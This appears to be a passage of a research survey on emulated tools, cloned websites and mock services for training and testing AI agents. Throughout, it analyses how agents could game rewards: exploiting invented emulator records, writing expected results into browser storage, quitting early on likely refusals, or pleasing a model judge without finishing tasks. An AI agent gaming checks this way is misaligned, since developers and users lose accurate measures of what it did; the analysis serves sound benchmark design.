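*EnvSimBench* (Liu, Hui and colleagues, 2026) tests how well models predict the effect of a tool call. To build it, the researchers ran an agent in the coded environments that Song and colleagues had generated for EnvScaler, and recorded the response to each call and the data before and after it. The benchmark contains 400 calls from 167 environments.

The model under test receives the complete data before the call, the call itself and the function's source code. It has to write the response and list every change to the data. A program then computes two scores:

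response score = 1 if ô = o, and 0 otherwise

data score = 1 if Apply(s, Δ̂) = s′, and 0 otherwise

Here o is the code's response and ô is the model's version. The data before and after the call are s and s′, and Δ̂ is the model's list of changes. The test covered seven models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

| Changes the call makes | Calls with all data right, lowest to highest model |
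|---|---|
| 0 | 99–100% |
| 1 | 36–72% |
| 2 | 8–28% |
| 3 | 24–36% |
| 4 | 6–30% |
| 5 | 0–4% |
| 6 | 0–8% |
| 7 to 12 | 4–28% |

The models got all the data right in only 10.0% to 23.0% of the 300 calls that change something. The partial recovery in the last row comes mostly from repetitive changes, such as blocking ten consecutive dates in a calendar. Some of the groups are small, but a larger set with 100 calls per row gave similar results, with 53–81% of calls right when they made one change and 1–6% when they made five.

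The data score is strict, because one wrong field counts as much as ten. Some fields are also impossible to predict, such as a timestamp that the code reads from the clock, but these appeared in only 23–28% of the failures on calls with three or more changes, so they don't explain most of those failures. Reasoning helped little. With it switched on, scores on calls that change something ranged from 19.0% to 24.7%. The models tested are no longer the best available, and newer ones may do better.

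The models often wrote a correct response but got the data wrong. On calls that change data, GLM-5 wrote exactly the right response 81.7% of the time but got all the data right only 21.3% of the time. For four of the seven models, at least half of the failures on calls with three or more changes came with a perfect response. The agent then gets no warning and may discover the error only when it looks up the record again.

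Liu and colleagues also describe errors that have nothing to do with complicated updates:

- A call added three valid wildlife observations. DeepSeek-V3.2 rejected them as duplicates made within a minute of each other, although they were more than 11 days apart. Three other models rejected valid latitudes as invalid.
- A call asked for an analysis of one stock, Toyota. DeepSeek-V3.2 reported analysing two and added a full set of figures for Sony.
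- A call marked a task as completed. The data in the prompt listed it as in progress, but DeepSeek-V3.2 replied that it was already complete. MiniMax-M2.7 replied that the task didn't exist.

In the first and third cases, the models seem to have applied rules that are common in such software but absent from the code they were given.

An invented refusal adds noise to training. Suppose all eight attempts make the same correct call, and the emulator wrongly refuses two of them, which then fail. GRPO gives the six successes an advantage of +0.58 each and the two failures −1.73 each, so the effects on the call itself cancel out. But if the two failed attempts happened to include an extra lookup or a longer greeting, GRPO will discourage that, even though it didn't cause the failures.

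This test gives the model more help than most training emulators get. Simia's airline emulator has no database or source code, so it has to reconstruct the state from the conversation. But it only has to be consistent with that conversation, while the benchmark requires the model to match one particular program. The benchmark's error rates therefore don't carry over directly to Simia.

### From risk tests to training

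Researchers first used emulated tools to test agents. *Identifying the Risks of LM Agents with an LM-Emulated Sandbox* (2023) introduced ToolEmu, in which a language model plays tools such as a bank account or an email service. Testers can check whether an agent would cause harm without having to build the tools or risk real damage. Invention is useful here because the emulator can create rare and dangerous situations on demand. Human reviewers judged that 68.8% of the failures found this way could happen in reality.

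*StableToolBench* (2024) used emulation for a different reason, to keep scores comparable over time. An earlier benchmark had agents call thousands of public web services, and its scores shifted as those services changed or stopped working. StableToolBench returns a stored response when it has one and otherwise has a language model write one. A later version, *StableToolBench-MirrorAPI* (2025), trained an emulator called MirrorAPI on recorded requests and responses from more than 7,000 real services. General assistants and most other trained emulators lack this basis in real behaviour.

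An emulator's error in a test affects one score. In training, the same error can shape the agent's habits.

### Simia's two stages

Simia first produces example conversations for fine-tuning. GPT-5 or o4-mini writes each conversation in a single response, including the customer's messages, the agent's reasoning and tool calls, and the tools' responses. Li and colleagues turned about 5,000 airline and retail conversations into 90,000, and 76 office tasks into 30,000. A program repairs broken formatting and discards conversations in which the agent calls tools that don't exist, but it doesn't check whether the tools' responses agree with each other.

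The second stage is reinforcement learning with GRPO. After each of the agent's messages, o4-mini writes the tool's response or, in the airline and retail tasks, the customer's next message. When the episode ends, o4-mini reads the conversation and gives a reward of 1 or 0. For the airline and retail tasks, it is instructed to fail an agent that broke the service rules, even if the customer got what they asked for. There is no final database, so the end state can't be checked.

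| Model and benchmark | Before training | After fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, τ²-bench airline and retail | 23.8% | 49.3% | 51.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, τ²-bench airline and retail | 14.7% | 40.1% | 42.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, OfficeBench | 19.2% | 42.6% | 49.6% |

On τ²-bench, nearly all the improvement came from fine-tuning, and reinforcement learning added 1.7 and 2.7 points. Much stronger models wrote both the agent's and the tools' parts of the fine-tuning conversations, so the gain may mostly come from imitating a better agent. It is weak evidence of the emulated tools' quality.

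On OfficeBench, a set of tasks with documents, spreadsheets, calendars and email, reinforcement learning added 7.0 points. Li and colleagues also trained an agent in the real OfficeBench environment. The agent trained with emulated tools did better than that agent on tasks with two applications (64.7% compared with 60.8%) and three (34.5% compared with 28.6%).

They attribute this to the emulator's better error messages. When an agent tried to schedule a meeting at a bad time, the original software returned a short, fixed failure message. The emulator explained that the meeting overlapped with a lunch break, and the agent corrected the time. Explanations like this can make a mock too easy, but the agent still did well on the benchmark afterwards.

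Two details weaken the comparison. The two-application scores are consistent with a test of 51 tasks, in which case they differ by two tasks. The emulator's prompt for OfficeBench also includes the task's data, so the result doesn't show that a model can replace the software without being given that data. τ²-bench has no equivalent comparison, because training in its original environment would also have required a simulated customer.

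A test by another team, Tang, Huang and colleagues (2026), raises further doubts about the trained model. In *Democratizing Tool Learning with Environments Fully Simulated*, they ran the published Simia version of Qwen3-8B on the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), a general test of tool use. It scored 2.0% on multi-turn tasks, compared with 39.9% for the original model. On τ²-bench, it did better than the original on airline tasks (38.0% against 24.0%) but worse on retail tasks (35.1% against 43.0%).

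Some of this may come from differences in format. Several other trained models scored close to zero on BFCL until Tang and colleagues changed how they presented the tools, and they didn't make this change for Simia. The two teams also report different retail scores for the same untrained model, 31.6% and 43.0%. Still, the result suggests that Simia's gains depend heavily on the tools and test setup being familiar.

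### Emulators built for the job

Calling a large commercial model for every tool response is expensive. Tang and colleagues estimate that one training run needs on the order of 100 million tokens from the model behind the environment. Several groups have therefore used smaller models and trained some of them as emulators.

GTM is a model with 1.5 billion parameters that can emulate more than 20,000 tools. Language models wrote and then checked most of its training material, including tool descriptions, calls, responses and error messages. A larger model judged 89.4% of GTM's responses acceptable, compared with 85.8% for a 14-billion-parameter model not trained for this task. This score measures whether a response is sensible and well formed, since there is no real service to compare it with.

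Ren and colleagues compared training with GTM to training with real tools in three settings, and tested the search and retrieval agents with the real tools.

| Task | Trained with GTM | Trained with the real tool |
|---|---|---|
| Web search, best score | 0.418 | 0.424 |
| Document retrieval, best score | 0.34, followed by a collapse | About 0.41 |
| Speeding up graphics-card programs, share at least as fast as the standard version | 5% | 8% |

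Training with GTM was about six times faster for search and 11 times faster for graphics-card programs. But in the search and retrieval experiments, GTM received the correct answers and used them to write its results. The near-tie on search therefore shows that an agent can learn to search with an emulator that already has the answer. A developer can't rely on this result when the answer is unknown. ZeroSearch, another emulated search engine, has also produced agents comparable to those trained with real search.

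The graphics-card experiment is more informative about accuracy because the researchers could run each program and check GTM's prediction. After extra training on this task, GTM's predictions of whether a program would compile were right 90.7% of the time, but it recognised only 71% of the programs that worked. An agent trained with it would therefore get no credit for many working programs, which may explain some of the gap between 5% and 8%.

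*CM2* (Zhang, Song and colleagues, 2026) emulates more than 5,000 tools. If the agent makes exactly the same call as in a recorded conversation, it receives the recorded response. Otherwise, a language model writes one, using other calls from the conversation as examples. The recordings are synthetic, so they keep the emulator consistent with the conversation but not with any real service.

Their main contribution is the reward. GPT-5 turns each recorded conversation into a checklist of yes-or-no questions. In a conversation about leasing a van, for example, one question is whether the agent suggested a cheaper option when the payment exceeded the customer's $500 limit. The reward is

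R = (1 / L) Σ_t Σ_c w_(t,c) y_(t,c)

where L is the number of turns, y is 1 if the agent satisfies item c on turn t, and the weights w for each turn add up to 1. An agent that earns 0.8 on the first turn and 0.5 on the second gets 0.65 overall. This gives partial credit and needs no final database, but the same model that writes the tools' responses also judges the checklist.

Reinforcement learning with this reward worked better than fine-tuning on the same conversations. Success rates were 26.8% versus 18.4% on τ²-bench and 36.5% versus 26.8% on BFCL's multi-turn tasks, and ToolSandbox scores were 68.2 versus 55.3. Both agents started from the same fine-tuned model. The experiment shows that the whole training method helped, but not how much the emulated tools contributed, because no agent trained with coded versions of them.

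*Scaling Agent Learning via Experience Synthesis* (2025) introduced DreamGym, which trains a model to reason about what an action would change before it describes the next state. The model also uses stored examples of earlier interactions, including real ones. The paper reports that agents trained only on this synthetic experience matched agents trained with ordinary reinforcement learning in some environments, and that a shorter period of training in the real environment afterwards improved them further.

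Tang and colleagues go furthest in avoiding real software. In their system, TRUSTEE, the eight-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B generates the tasks, simulates the customer and the tools, and grades the result. The only outside material is a collection of tool descriptions. The system makes tasks harder when the agent's average reward is high and easier when it is low.

An agent that started from the same Qwen3-8B model improved from 39.9% to 46.4% on BFCL's multi-turn tasks. Its gains on the three τ²-bench domains were only 1.8 to 2.6 points, with wide and heavily overlapping confidence intervals. The emulator was no stronger than the agent, so the BFCL gain can't come simply from copying a better model.

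### Better scores without accurate tools

Tang and colleagues argue that an emulator doesn't have to reproduce the world. If an agent asks for the weather in Seattle, the emulator can report light rain on a sunny day, because the agent still has to choose the right tool, supply the city and date, read the response and use it in its answer. The argument is convincing for this kind of lookup, and it explains how training with inaccurate tools can produce better agents.

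A language model simulates a tool less well when one call depends on another. If an agent cancels a reservation and then looks it up, the second response should show the cancellation. If it often doesn't, training gives the agent little reason to check. If the model invents refusals, the agent could also learn to retry calls that a real service has rejected for good reason.

Ratings by another language model are a poor guide to this kind of accuracy. Tang and colleagues had Qwen3-8B emulate tools from EnvScaler, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro rated the simulation 4.82 out of 5. In Liu and colleagues' benchmark, which also draws on EnvScaler, much larger models got all the data right in less than a quarter of the calls that changed something. The two tests differ in their tasks and prompts, but the contrast suggests that a model judge can rate a conversation as convincing while missing errors that a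 program would catch.

A larger emulator doesn't guarantee a better agent either. When Tang and colleagues replaced Qwen3-8B with a 397-billion-parameter model as the environment, the Qwen3-8B agent scored 41.3% on BFCL's multi-turn tasks, lower than the 46.4% above. They had compressed the larger model to save memory, and it also wrote the tasks and awarded the rewards, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of the tools' accuracy. But it does show that developers can't infer the accuracy of an agent's training environment from its benchmark score.

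### Do agents exploit emulator errors?

None of the work described here documents an agent that learned to exploit a particular error in an emulated tool, although the conditions for it exist. Suppose an agent guesses a reservation number and the emulator invents a matching booking. A judge that sees only the conversation would have no basis for marking the guess as an error. Guessing lets the agent skip asking the user for the number, so GRPO would reinforce it for the same reason that it reinforces hasty cancellation with a permissive mock.

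Some designs make this more likely. In TRUSTEE, the model playing the tool has access to the customer's ultimate goal, so it could return useful information even when the agent calls the tool with the wrong arguments. In Simia, TRUSTEE and CM2, one model both writes the responses and judges the outcome, and it may fail to detect information it made up. Tang and colleagues compared their judge with a rule-based scorer, which marked 28% of the attempts the judge had approved as wrong. But the scorer was too strict. A manual review of 20 attempts it had marked as wrong found that half were correct.

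The collapse in GTM's retrieval experiment is the closest thing to a case of an agent exploiting a language model that plays the tool. The agent's accuracy with the real tool rose until about step 40 of training, then fell sharply. Ren and colleagues attribute this to accumulating errors. Exploitation could produce the same curve, because GTM had the answers and might have returned them even for vague queries that a real retrieval system would handle badly. A training reward that kept rising during the collapse would point to exploitation, as it did in the LOGIGEN temperature experiment, but the paper reports neither the training rewards nor the agent's queries for this run. Using GTM for the first 30 steps and the real tool for the other 70 avoided the collapse and worked as well as using the real tool for all 100, but saved little time.

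Training also collapsed in some of Zhang and colleagues' experiments when they assigned rewards to individual steps or turns instead of the whole conversation. They attribute the collapse to noise from the emulated tools and the judge, which destabilised training. The fall in reward fits that explanation, because reward should have risen if the agent had found a flaw to exploit.

A more direct test would be to count how often an agent guesses IDs before and after training with an emulator, and how often the emulator invents a record in response. The same agent could then make those calls to a coded version of the tool, where a wrong ID returns an error.

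## Can a cloned website and a check of its final data show that a task was done?

A site clone is a copy of a website that developers host themselves. Its code computes responses from stored data, so it doesn't invent bookings or contradict itself as a model-emulated tool can. A program can also compare the data before and after an attempt. This comparison shows whether the agent made the right change, if it also covers the data that should have stayed the same. It doesn't show what the agent told the user or whether it broke any rules along the way.

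Several audits have measured the errors made by checks of a cloned website's final data. Much less evidence compares agents' results on clones with their results on live sites, and most of it comes from one study.

### How a clone works

*WebArena* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2023) set the pattern that later clones follow. Live websites change their content and use CAPTCHAs, puzzles that block automated visitors, so two agents tested a month apart might not face the same task. The researchers instead hosted their own shop, forum, code-sharing site and store-management system, along with a map and a copy of Wikipedia. They used open-source software and data sampled from real sites. The code-sharing site is based on the actual GitLab program, so it is closer to a sandboxed real service than to an imitation.

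An episode runs like this:

1. A container, which packages the site's program with its data, starts up, and a script restores the data to a fixed starting state.
2. The agent receives a task, such as asking on the forum whether one needs a car in New York.
3. The agent sees each page as a screenshot, as HTML or as a simplified list of the page's elements, and it clicks, types, scrolls or opens an address.
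4. When the agent stops, a program looks up the relevant content and tests it. For the forum task, it opens the newest post and checks that the address contains "/f/nyc" and the text contains "a car in NYC".

A post saying "Nobody needs a car in NYC" would pass this check too.

WebArena's 812 tasks run on packaged copies of websites, which protects them from changes to the live sites, but files can still go missing. *Web$hell* (2026) could run only 789 tasks of a revised version because the Wikipedia data could not be downloaded.

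### Newer clones

*REAL* (Garg, VanWeelden and colleagues, 2025) clones 11 consumer sites, including Airbnb, Amazon and Gmail. Prices, availability and dates never change, so every attempt starts under the same conditions. Each clone keeps its data in the browser, and opening a particular address clears it. This setup is convenient for testing but risky for training, because REAL can give agents enough control of the browser to run their own code inside the page. An agent could in principle write the expected order into the browser's storage without using the site to place it.

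In 2026, several groups had coding agents build the clones. *WebHarbor* (2026) combined such agents with 57 volunteers. In a pilot with 26 sites, 13 had visual faults and 14 had broken or shallow interactions, such as buttons that did nothing. Reviewers therefore went through each later site two or three times, for one to two hours each time.

*WebAnything* (Xie, Cai and colleagues, 2026) automated the reviews as well. One agent explores and rebuilds a site, and a separate one checks the result. Recorded model calls cost an average of $2.63 per site, though that figure omits some calls. *Weblica* (2026) includes thousands of invented sites that don't copy a particular original. They reset in about 50 to 150 milliseconds, which matters when training needs many attempts.

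| Suite | Sites | Tasks | Builders |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena | 6 | 812 | People, using open-source software |
| REAL | 11 | 112 | People, imitating well-known sites |
| WebHarbor | 153 | 3,518 | Coding agents and human reviewers |
| WebAnything | 244 | 12,984 | Coding agents |
| Weblica, training set | 2,560 | 44,227 | A coding agent, inventing the sites |

A coding agent is a poor judge of its own clone. In Xie and colleagues' records, the builder's own checks passed in 219 of 229 reports, but the separate checker found faults in 39. A clone's appearance is also a poor guide to how well it works. On five sites that both WebAnything and WebHarbor had rebuilt, three people compared 14 page states with the originals and judged WebAnything's version closer in 12 cases and tied in two. But WebAnything's version passed 63.3% of the interaction tests, compared with 76.7% for WebHarbor's. The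 interaction tests probably matter more for training, because an agent has to operate the site.

### From two snapshots to a score

An end-state check saves the data before the agent starts and again after it stops. It then lists every record that differs between the two snapshots, D, and compares this list with the target changes, D*. A narrow check looks for only some of the target changes and passes the attempt if D contains them, whatever else D contains. An exact match requires D = D*.

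Suppose a customer wants a blue kettle sent to their office at 5 Mill Lane by Friday. The shop offers free delivery by courier or by post, and both would arrive in time. The reference solution uses the courier. In attempt A, the agent replaces the customer's default address with the office address and then places the order. In attempt B, it leaves the default address alone but chooses post. (The example is invented.)

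| | Target | Attempt A | Attempt B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Item ordered | Blue kettle | Blue kettle | Blue kettle |
| Order sent to | 5 Mill Lane | 5 Mill Lane | 5 Mill Lane |
| Delivery method | Courier | Courier | Post |
| Customer's default address | 12 Elm Road | 5 Mill Lane | 12 Elm Road |
| Narrow check of item and destination | | Pass | Pass |
| Exact match | | Fail | Fail |

Each check gives A and B the same score, although A will send the customer's future parcels to the wrong place and B did nothing wrong. With the narrow check, GRPO gives both attempts the same advantage, so training does not discourage the agent from changing the profile. With the exact match, an otherwise perfect attempt gets a negative advantage for choosing post whenever another attempt in the group happens to choose the courier, so the agent learns to guess what the reference solution did.

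A better check would require the right item and destination, accept either delivery method, and allow no other changes except automatic ones, such as a lower stock count. But someone has to anticipate the valid solutions. τ-bench's tightly worded instructions make much of this work unnecessary, but real customers seldom make such precise requests.

REAL checks the differences between snapshots against a list of required values, so it covers only what is on that list. For questions the agent must answer in words, it uses a language-model judge. *WAREX* (2025), which tests agents on failing websites, used that judge for all of REAL's tasks and described it as more accurate than the stored-data check.

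### An agent that does nothing

*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) provides a checklist for avoiding these problems. The target should include every end state that a successful attempt could produce. The check should also cover data unrelated to the task. The target should be complicated enough that an agent can't reach it by luck or with a trivial change.

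τ-bench failed the last of these requirements. In one task, a customer asks to cancel a flight and get a refund, but the ticket is non-refundable. The agent should look up the booking and decline, which leaves the database unchanged. An agent that ends the conversation immediately also leaves it unchanged, and passes. Zhu and colleagues found that such an agent succeeds on 38% of the airline tasks, more than an agent based on GPT-4o, and on 6% of the retail tasks. An agent that simply outputs all the data gets 40% and 9.6%, because a few more tasks only look for a short piece of text, such as "4", in its messages.

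Measuring consistency doesn't expose this problem. The agent that does nothing passes the same tasks every time, so its pass^8 is also 38%, whereas a real agent's score falls as more successes are required.

In training, an agent that never did anything would still lose reward on the other tasks. But an agent could learn to give up early on requests that look likely to end in a refusal, since it would earn the same reward as if it had checked the booking and explained the rule. A developer can easily measure the problem by running the do-nothing agent first. To fix it, the developer has to make the reward require either an explicit refusal with the right reason or evidence that the agent looked up the booking.

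τ²-bench didn't remove this weakness from the airline and retail domains just by adding a new one, because they kept the same two conditions for success. Its telecom tasks are better protected. The customer's phone starts out with a fault, so an agent that does nothing should fail.

### WebArena's errors and their repair

WebArena's checks have been both too lenient and too strict. Zhu and colleagues found that the checks overestimated agents' performance by 1.4% to 5.2%. Some accepted answers that contained the right text among irrelevant material. For tasks with no possible answer, a language-model judge accepted an empty reply. The judge also passed an agent whose two figures added up to 53 minutes when the correct travel time was 63.

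Gan, He and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite*, looked for the opposite error, where a checker rejects an attempt that met the request. They ran GPT 5.5 on a 165-task subset in four configurations and had people review every failure. In each configuration, the original checker had wrongly rejected 9 to 14 attempts, which lowered the success rate by 5.45 to 8.49 percentage points. After correction, the best configuration rose from 51 successes to 63. Common causes were correct answers in the wrong format, completed changes that the checker missed, and agents that got a valid result but stopped in a way the checker didn't accept. Because nobody reviewed the attempts that passed, the corrected scores could still include false successes.

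*WebArena Verified* audited all 812 tasks and repaired many of these defects. It clarified ambiguous instructions and replaced text searches with comparisons that accept different ways of writing the same date or amount. For one baseline agent, the changes reduced wrongly rejected attempts by about 11%.

The new version also dropped the language-model judge. The agent now returns a structured answer that states what kind of action it took and whether it succeeded. ServiceNow's *Welcome to WebArena-Verified*, the benchmark's documentation, gives an example of why this helps. Under the original check, an agent that had to report some data could pass by opening the right page without reporting anything, but now it fails. For impossible tasks, the agent has to give a specific status, such as "not found" or "permission denied", so an empty reply no longer passes.

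One ambiguous task asked for the "full address" of airports near Niagara Falls, and agents interpreted it differently. According to ServiceNow's *v1.0.0* release notes, the repaired task asks for the name, state and ZIP code.

The repaired benchmark also checks recorded network requests instead of particular page elements, so a redesign doesn't break the check. The requests show which pages the agent opened, what it submitted and whether the server accepted it. But according to ServiceNow's *Network Event-Based Evaluation*, the requests can't show what text appeared on the page or what data the site kept only in the browser. With one setting, any matching request is enough, so an agent could submit the right change, undo it and still pass unless another check caught the reversal.

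This method can also reject other valid ways of doing a task. *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* (2026) tested an agent that calls a site's programming interface instead of clicking through its pages. The researchers had to build a different set of checks, because the repaired ones required a specific request from a browser. For some tasks they went back to WebArena's original checks of the answer or the final state, which don't depend on how the agent does the task.

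### What the final data can't show

Even a perfect comparison of two snapshots misses anything that leaves both of them unchanged. In the flight example, this could include:

| What the check misses | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Information given to the user | The agent cancels the right trip but says the refund will arrive tomorrow | Compare the agent's statements with the required facts |
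| Damage that the agent later undoes | It cancels the wrong trip and then restores it | Check the data after every action |
| Broken rules that leave no trace | It opens another customer's booking, or cancels without confirmation | Check the log of actions and messages |
| Effects outside the database | It emails the itinerary to the wrong person | Record outgoing messages and payments, and include them in the snapshot |

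The second case can do more harm on a real site than on a clone. After a real cancellation, someone else may take the seat or the fare may rise before the agent can rebook. If a clone's seats and prices never change, the agent can fully undo its mistake, so training there gives it little reason to check before it acts.

Some environments combine several kinds of check. Scale AI's *Website Verifiers* include checks of the database and the session log, and checks against a written list of criteria. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2026) uses 10 artificial sites and 1,800 tasks to evaluate agents on the states they pass through as well as the final one. In mock services, LOGIGEN's penalties for forbidden calls and ToolSandbox's "minefields" (events that must not occur) also catch errors that a check of the final state could miss.

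Adding checks also increases the chance of rejecting a valid solution. A log check should therefore look only for actions the agent must take, such as obtaining confirmation, or must not take.

### What clones leave out

REAL starts its sites with the user already logged in and deliberately leaves out CAPTCHAs and other bot checks. An agent trained there can't learn to enter a password, or to stop and ask the user for help when a site blocks it. When *WebHarbor* turned off WebArena's automatic login and put the account details in the task, the success rates of four small agents fell by 1.8 to 4.9 percentage points. In WebHarbor's own clones, 31.8% of tasks require a login.

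Bot checks are a larger obstacle on live sites. They blocked about 38% of the tasks in Online-Mind2Web, a benchmark that uses live websites, in the team's experiments. In WebVoyager, another live-site benchmark, 22% of the tasks were out of date because the sites had changed.

Pop-ups and slow or failed pages are easier to add, as are the errors missing from mock services. REAL has settings for delays and for failures such as a ride that can't be booked. *WAREX* adds network faults, pop-ups and other site failures to existing benchmarks, and success rates drop significantly.

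Developers can also vary a clone's layout. *TimeWarp* (2026) hosts several versions of the same sites to test whether agents can cope with a redesign. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026) points out that REAL doesn't systematically vary its layouts or starting data. An agent trained on one fixed version could learn where a button is instead of how to recognise it.

Changing stock levels are harder to reproduce, because every attempt at a task needs to face the same conditions. A clone could script the changes so that, for example, the last blue kettle always sells out after the agent's tenth action. Every attempt would then face the same change, but an agent that met it often enough could learn to expect it.

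### The same agents on clones and live sites

The *WebHarbor* team compared four agents' scores on WebVoyager's live sites with their scores on clones of the same sites.

| Agent | Live sites | Clones | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 66.4% | 76.4% | +10.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 52.6% | 62.8% | +10.2 |
| GPT-5.1 | 55.9% | 74.7% | +18.8 |
| Orchard-4B | 74.1% | 78.5% | +4.4 |

All four agents did better on the clones, and their ranking stayed the same, but two unrelated rankings of four agents would match about 4% of the time by chance. The gaps between agents were less consistent. GPT-5.1 was 10.5 points behind the larger Qwen model on the live sites but only 1.7 points behind on the clones. Clones may therefore be good enough for choosing between clearly different agents, but their scores don't predict how often an agent will succeed on the live web.

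The team attributes the higher scores to outdated tasks and blocked access on the live sites, but that may be only part of the explanation. Qwen3-VL-4B's live score equals one that the paper elsewhere takes from an earlier study, and that score excludes invalid attempts, such as those stopped by a CAPTCHA. If the two scores are the same result, blocked access can't explain that model's 10-point difference. The clones may be easier to use.

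The team also trained a four-billion-parameter agent on the clones and compared it with OpenWebRL-4B, which had learned on live sites. Both agents started from the same fine-tuned model and used the same type of reinforcement learning. The clone-trained agent scored higher on the live sites of both WebVoyager (81.2% against 74.1%) and Online-Mind2Web (70.4% against 67.0%), although its training set included none of WebVoyager's sites. This is encouraging evidence for training on clones, but it comes from one small model. The scores for OpenWebRL-4B also come from the earlier study, when the live sites may have been different.

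In WebHarbor's training run, GPT-4.1 provided the reward by judging the agent's final answer, so the result is not evidence that end-state checks work as a training reward. On WebHarbor's own 306 test tasks, training raised the agent's success rate from 35.5% to 41.5% according to a model-based judge, but only from 29.1% to 30.0% according to scripted checks of the data and the answer. The agent may have become better at convincing a judge without completing many more tasks. The scripted checks may also have rejected valid solutions, since they also gave GPT-6 Astra a lower score than the judge did (86.7% against 95.4%). Finding out which explanation is right would require reviewing the attempts on which the judge and the scripted checks disagree, including those that passed only the scripted checks.

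## How can a mock service be checked against the real one?

Developers can check a mock service by sending the same calls to it and to the real service and comparing the responses, which software engineers call differential testing. This identifies the mock's wrong responses, while comparing an agent's success rates on the two services does not. In mocks of Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services, differential testing has found many errors that the developers' own tests missed. Few agent researchers have reported using it.

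### Recording and replaying real responses

A simpler approach is to store what the real service said and repeat it. Record-replay has four steps:

1. A program between the client and the real service saves each request with its response.
2. It strips out access tokens, card numbers and personal details. Each replacement has to be consistent, because a later request may concern the same customer.
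3. During training, it looks for a saved request that matches the agent's new one.
4. It returns the stored response, or an error if nothing matches.

Replay takes less than a millisecond and always gives the same answer to the same request, which suits GRPO's repeated attempts. But if the agent looks up a booking, cancels it and looks it up again, a simple replay shows an active booking both times because the two lookups are identical requests. A request that contains the current time or a new random ID never exactly matches a recorded one. The mock also can't return a refusal unless one was recorded.

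*MIRAGE* (Zhang, 2026) tested replay on 110 scenarios from small applications made up of several services. One payment service declines charges above $100, but the recordings contained no declined payment, so the replay approved a charge of $100.01. Replay reproduced the values that the calling program relied on in at most 1% of scenarios. This is close to a worst case, because the test concentrated on errors and unusual requests, and the recordings lacked the content of the responses. A more flexible method that adapted real recorded content reached 7%. A language model reached 93% when it could read the service's source code and 18% when it could not, and developers seldom have the code when they imitate another company's service.

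Replay has also served as a training environment. For *Firefly*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had a strong model explore about 1,000 real tools and saved every call. They then trained a four-billion-parameter agent with GRPO on tasks built from those recordings. This is what happened to 124,765 calls that the agent made in tests before and during training:

| Outcome | Share of calls |
|---|---|
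| Exact match, stored response returned | 33.1% |
| A language model judged the call equivalent to a recorded one and returned the stored response | 18.4% |
| A language model wrote a response based on similar recordings | 13.8% |
| Rejected with an error | 34.7% |

The researchers argue that a rejected call was probably unnecessary, since every task came from a recorded solution. But they acknowledge a risk that an agent will find a valid solution nobody recorded and get an error for it. They also avoided the double-lookup problem by keeping only servers that need no login and store nothing between calls, which excludes most of what a customer-service agent does.

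A store of recorded responses can also come to include made-up ones. *ParaAgent* (Yue, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained a model on 241,949 real requests and responses to answer calls that its recordings didn't cover. The system saves the model's answers alongside the real ones. This keeps answers consistent when a call is repeated, but it also means that a wrong answer is returned every time.

### A three-call comparison

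Differential testing can check a mock however its developers built it. Suppose a developer creates a booking, cancels it and cancels it again, on both the mock and the real service. (The example is invented.)

| Call | Real service | Mock | Match? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Create a booking | Success, booking R-88413, 10:02:07 | Success, booking 1, 10:02:09 | Yes |
| Cancel it | Success, refund pending | Success, refund pending | Yes |
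| Cancel it again | Error 409, already cancelled | Success, refund pending | No |

The booking numbers and times in the first row differ, as they would between any two bookings. The program therefore normalises the responses before comparing them, replacing both booking numbers with "booking A" wherever they appear and ignoring the exact times. Sending the same sequence to the real service twice helps identify fields that vary even when the requests are identical. Normalising too much can hide errors. For example, a program that ignored all amounts would miss a wrong refund.

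The program then compares the two services' status (success or a particular error), content, and stored data. In this case, a final lookup might find one refund on the real service and two on the mock. An agent trained on this mock could learn to repeat a cancellation whenever it is unsure, instead of looking up the booking as it should.

Checking the stored data matters because a mock's responses can match the real service's even when its data doesn't. In *Fidelity of Cloud Emulators*, Mazhar, Alam and colleagues (2025) found seven such cases. In one, a client asks to restore a deleted storage container. Microsoft's cloud restores the container with its contents, while the emulator returns the same response but creates an empty container.

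After the first mismatch, the mock and the real service may hold different data, so later mismatches may only be consequences of the first. Mazhar and colleagues stop the sequence there. Another option is to copy the real service's starting data into the mock before each test. Otherwise, the mock can fail because it lacks a customer named in the request.

If agents will use a mock service, its error messages should give the same useful information as the real ones, as well as matching their error codes. *A Case for Learned Cloud Emulators* (Bhatnagar, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) proposes that error codes match exactly but that the wording of messages can vary. That is sensible for a program that reads only the code, but an agent reads the message too. When a client asks Microsoft's queue service for too many messages, it returns an error stating that the number must be between 1 and 32, while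 the mock returns only "Bad Request". An agent could use the stated range to correct its call, but with only "Bad Request" it would have to guess.

### What testing found in cloud emulators

The best evidence on how often imitations differ from the real service comes from cloud emulators, programs that imitate cloud services on a developer's computer. Mazhar and colleagues tested Azurite, Microsoft's emulator of its own services, and LocalStack, an independent emulator of Amazon's. They found that 94 of 255 functions (37%) could behave differently from the real ones.

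These emulators are mature products with their own tests. LocalStack certifies functions by five methods, including tests that compare its responses with saved snapshots. Yet 22 of its 60 faulty functions had passed all five. One reason is that developers build emulators from machine-readable specifications, which leave a lot out. The specification for Microsoft's file-storage service gives limits on allowed values for only 63 of 107 parameters. Permission requirements often appear only in the written documentation, and emulators tend to accept calls that lack the required permission.

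The researchers also ran the test suites of ten open-source projects on both the emulators and the real services. Exactly 100 tests gave different results, and 96 of them passed on the emulator but failed on the real service. One project accounts for 79 of the 100, so the proportion may not hold elsewhere. A plausible reason for the imbalance is that nine of the ten projects routinely test on emulators. Their developers would already have worked around anything the emulator wrongly refused, but would have had no reason to notice what it wrongly accepted.

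Reinforcement learning should have the same effect. An agent learns to avoid calls that the mock wrongly refuses but keeps making calls that the mock wrongly accepts. The differences that remain after training should therefore mostly be cases where the mock is too permissive.

### Which calls to test

No developer can test every possible sequence, so the result depends on how they choose.

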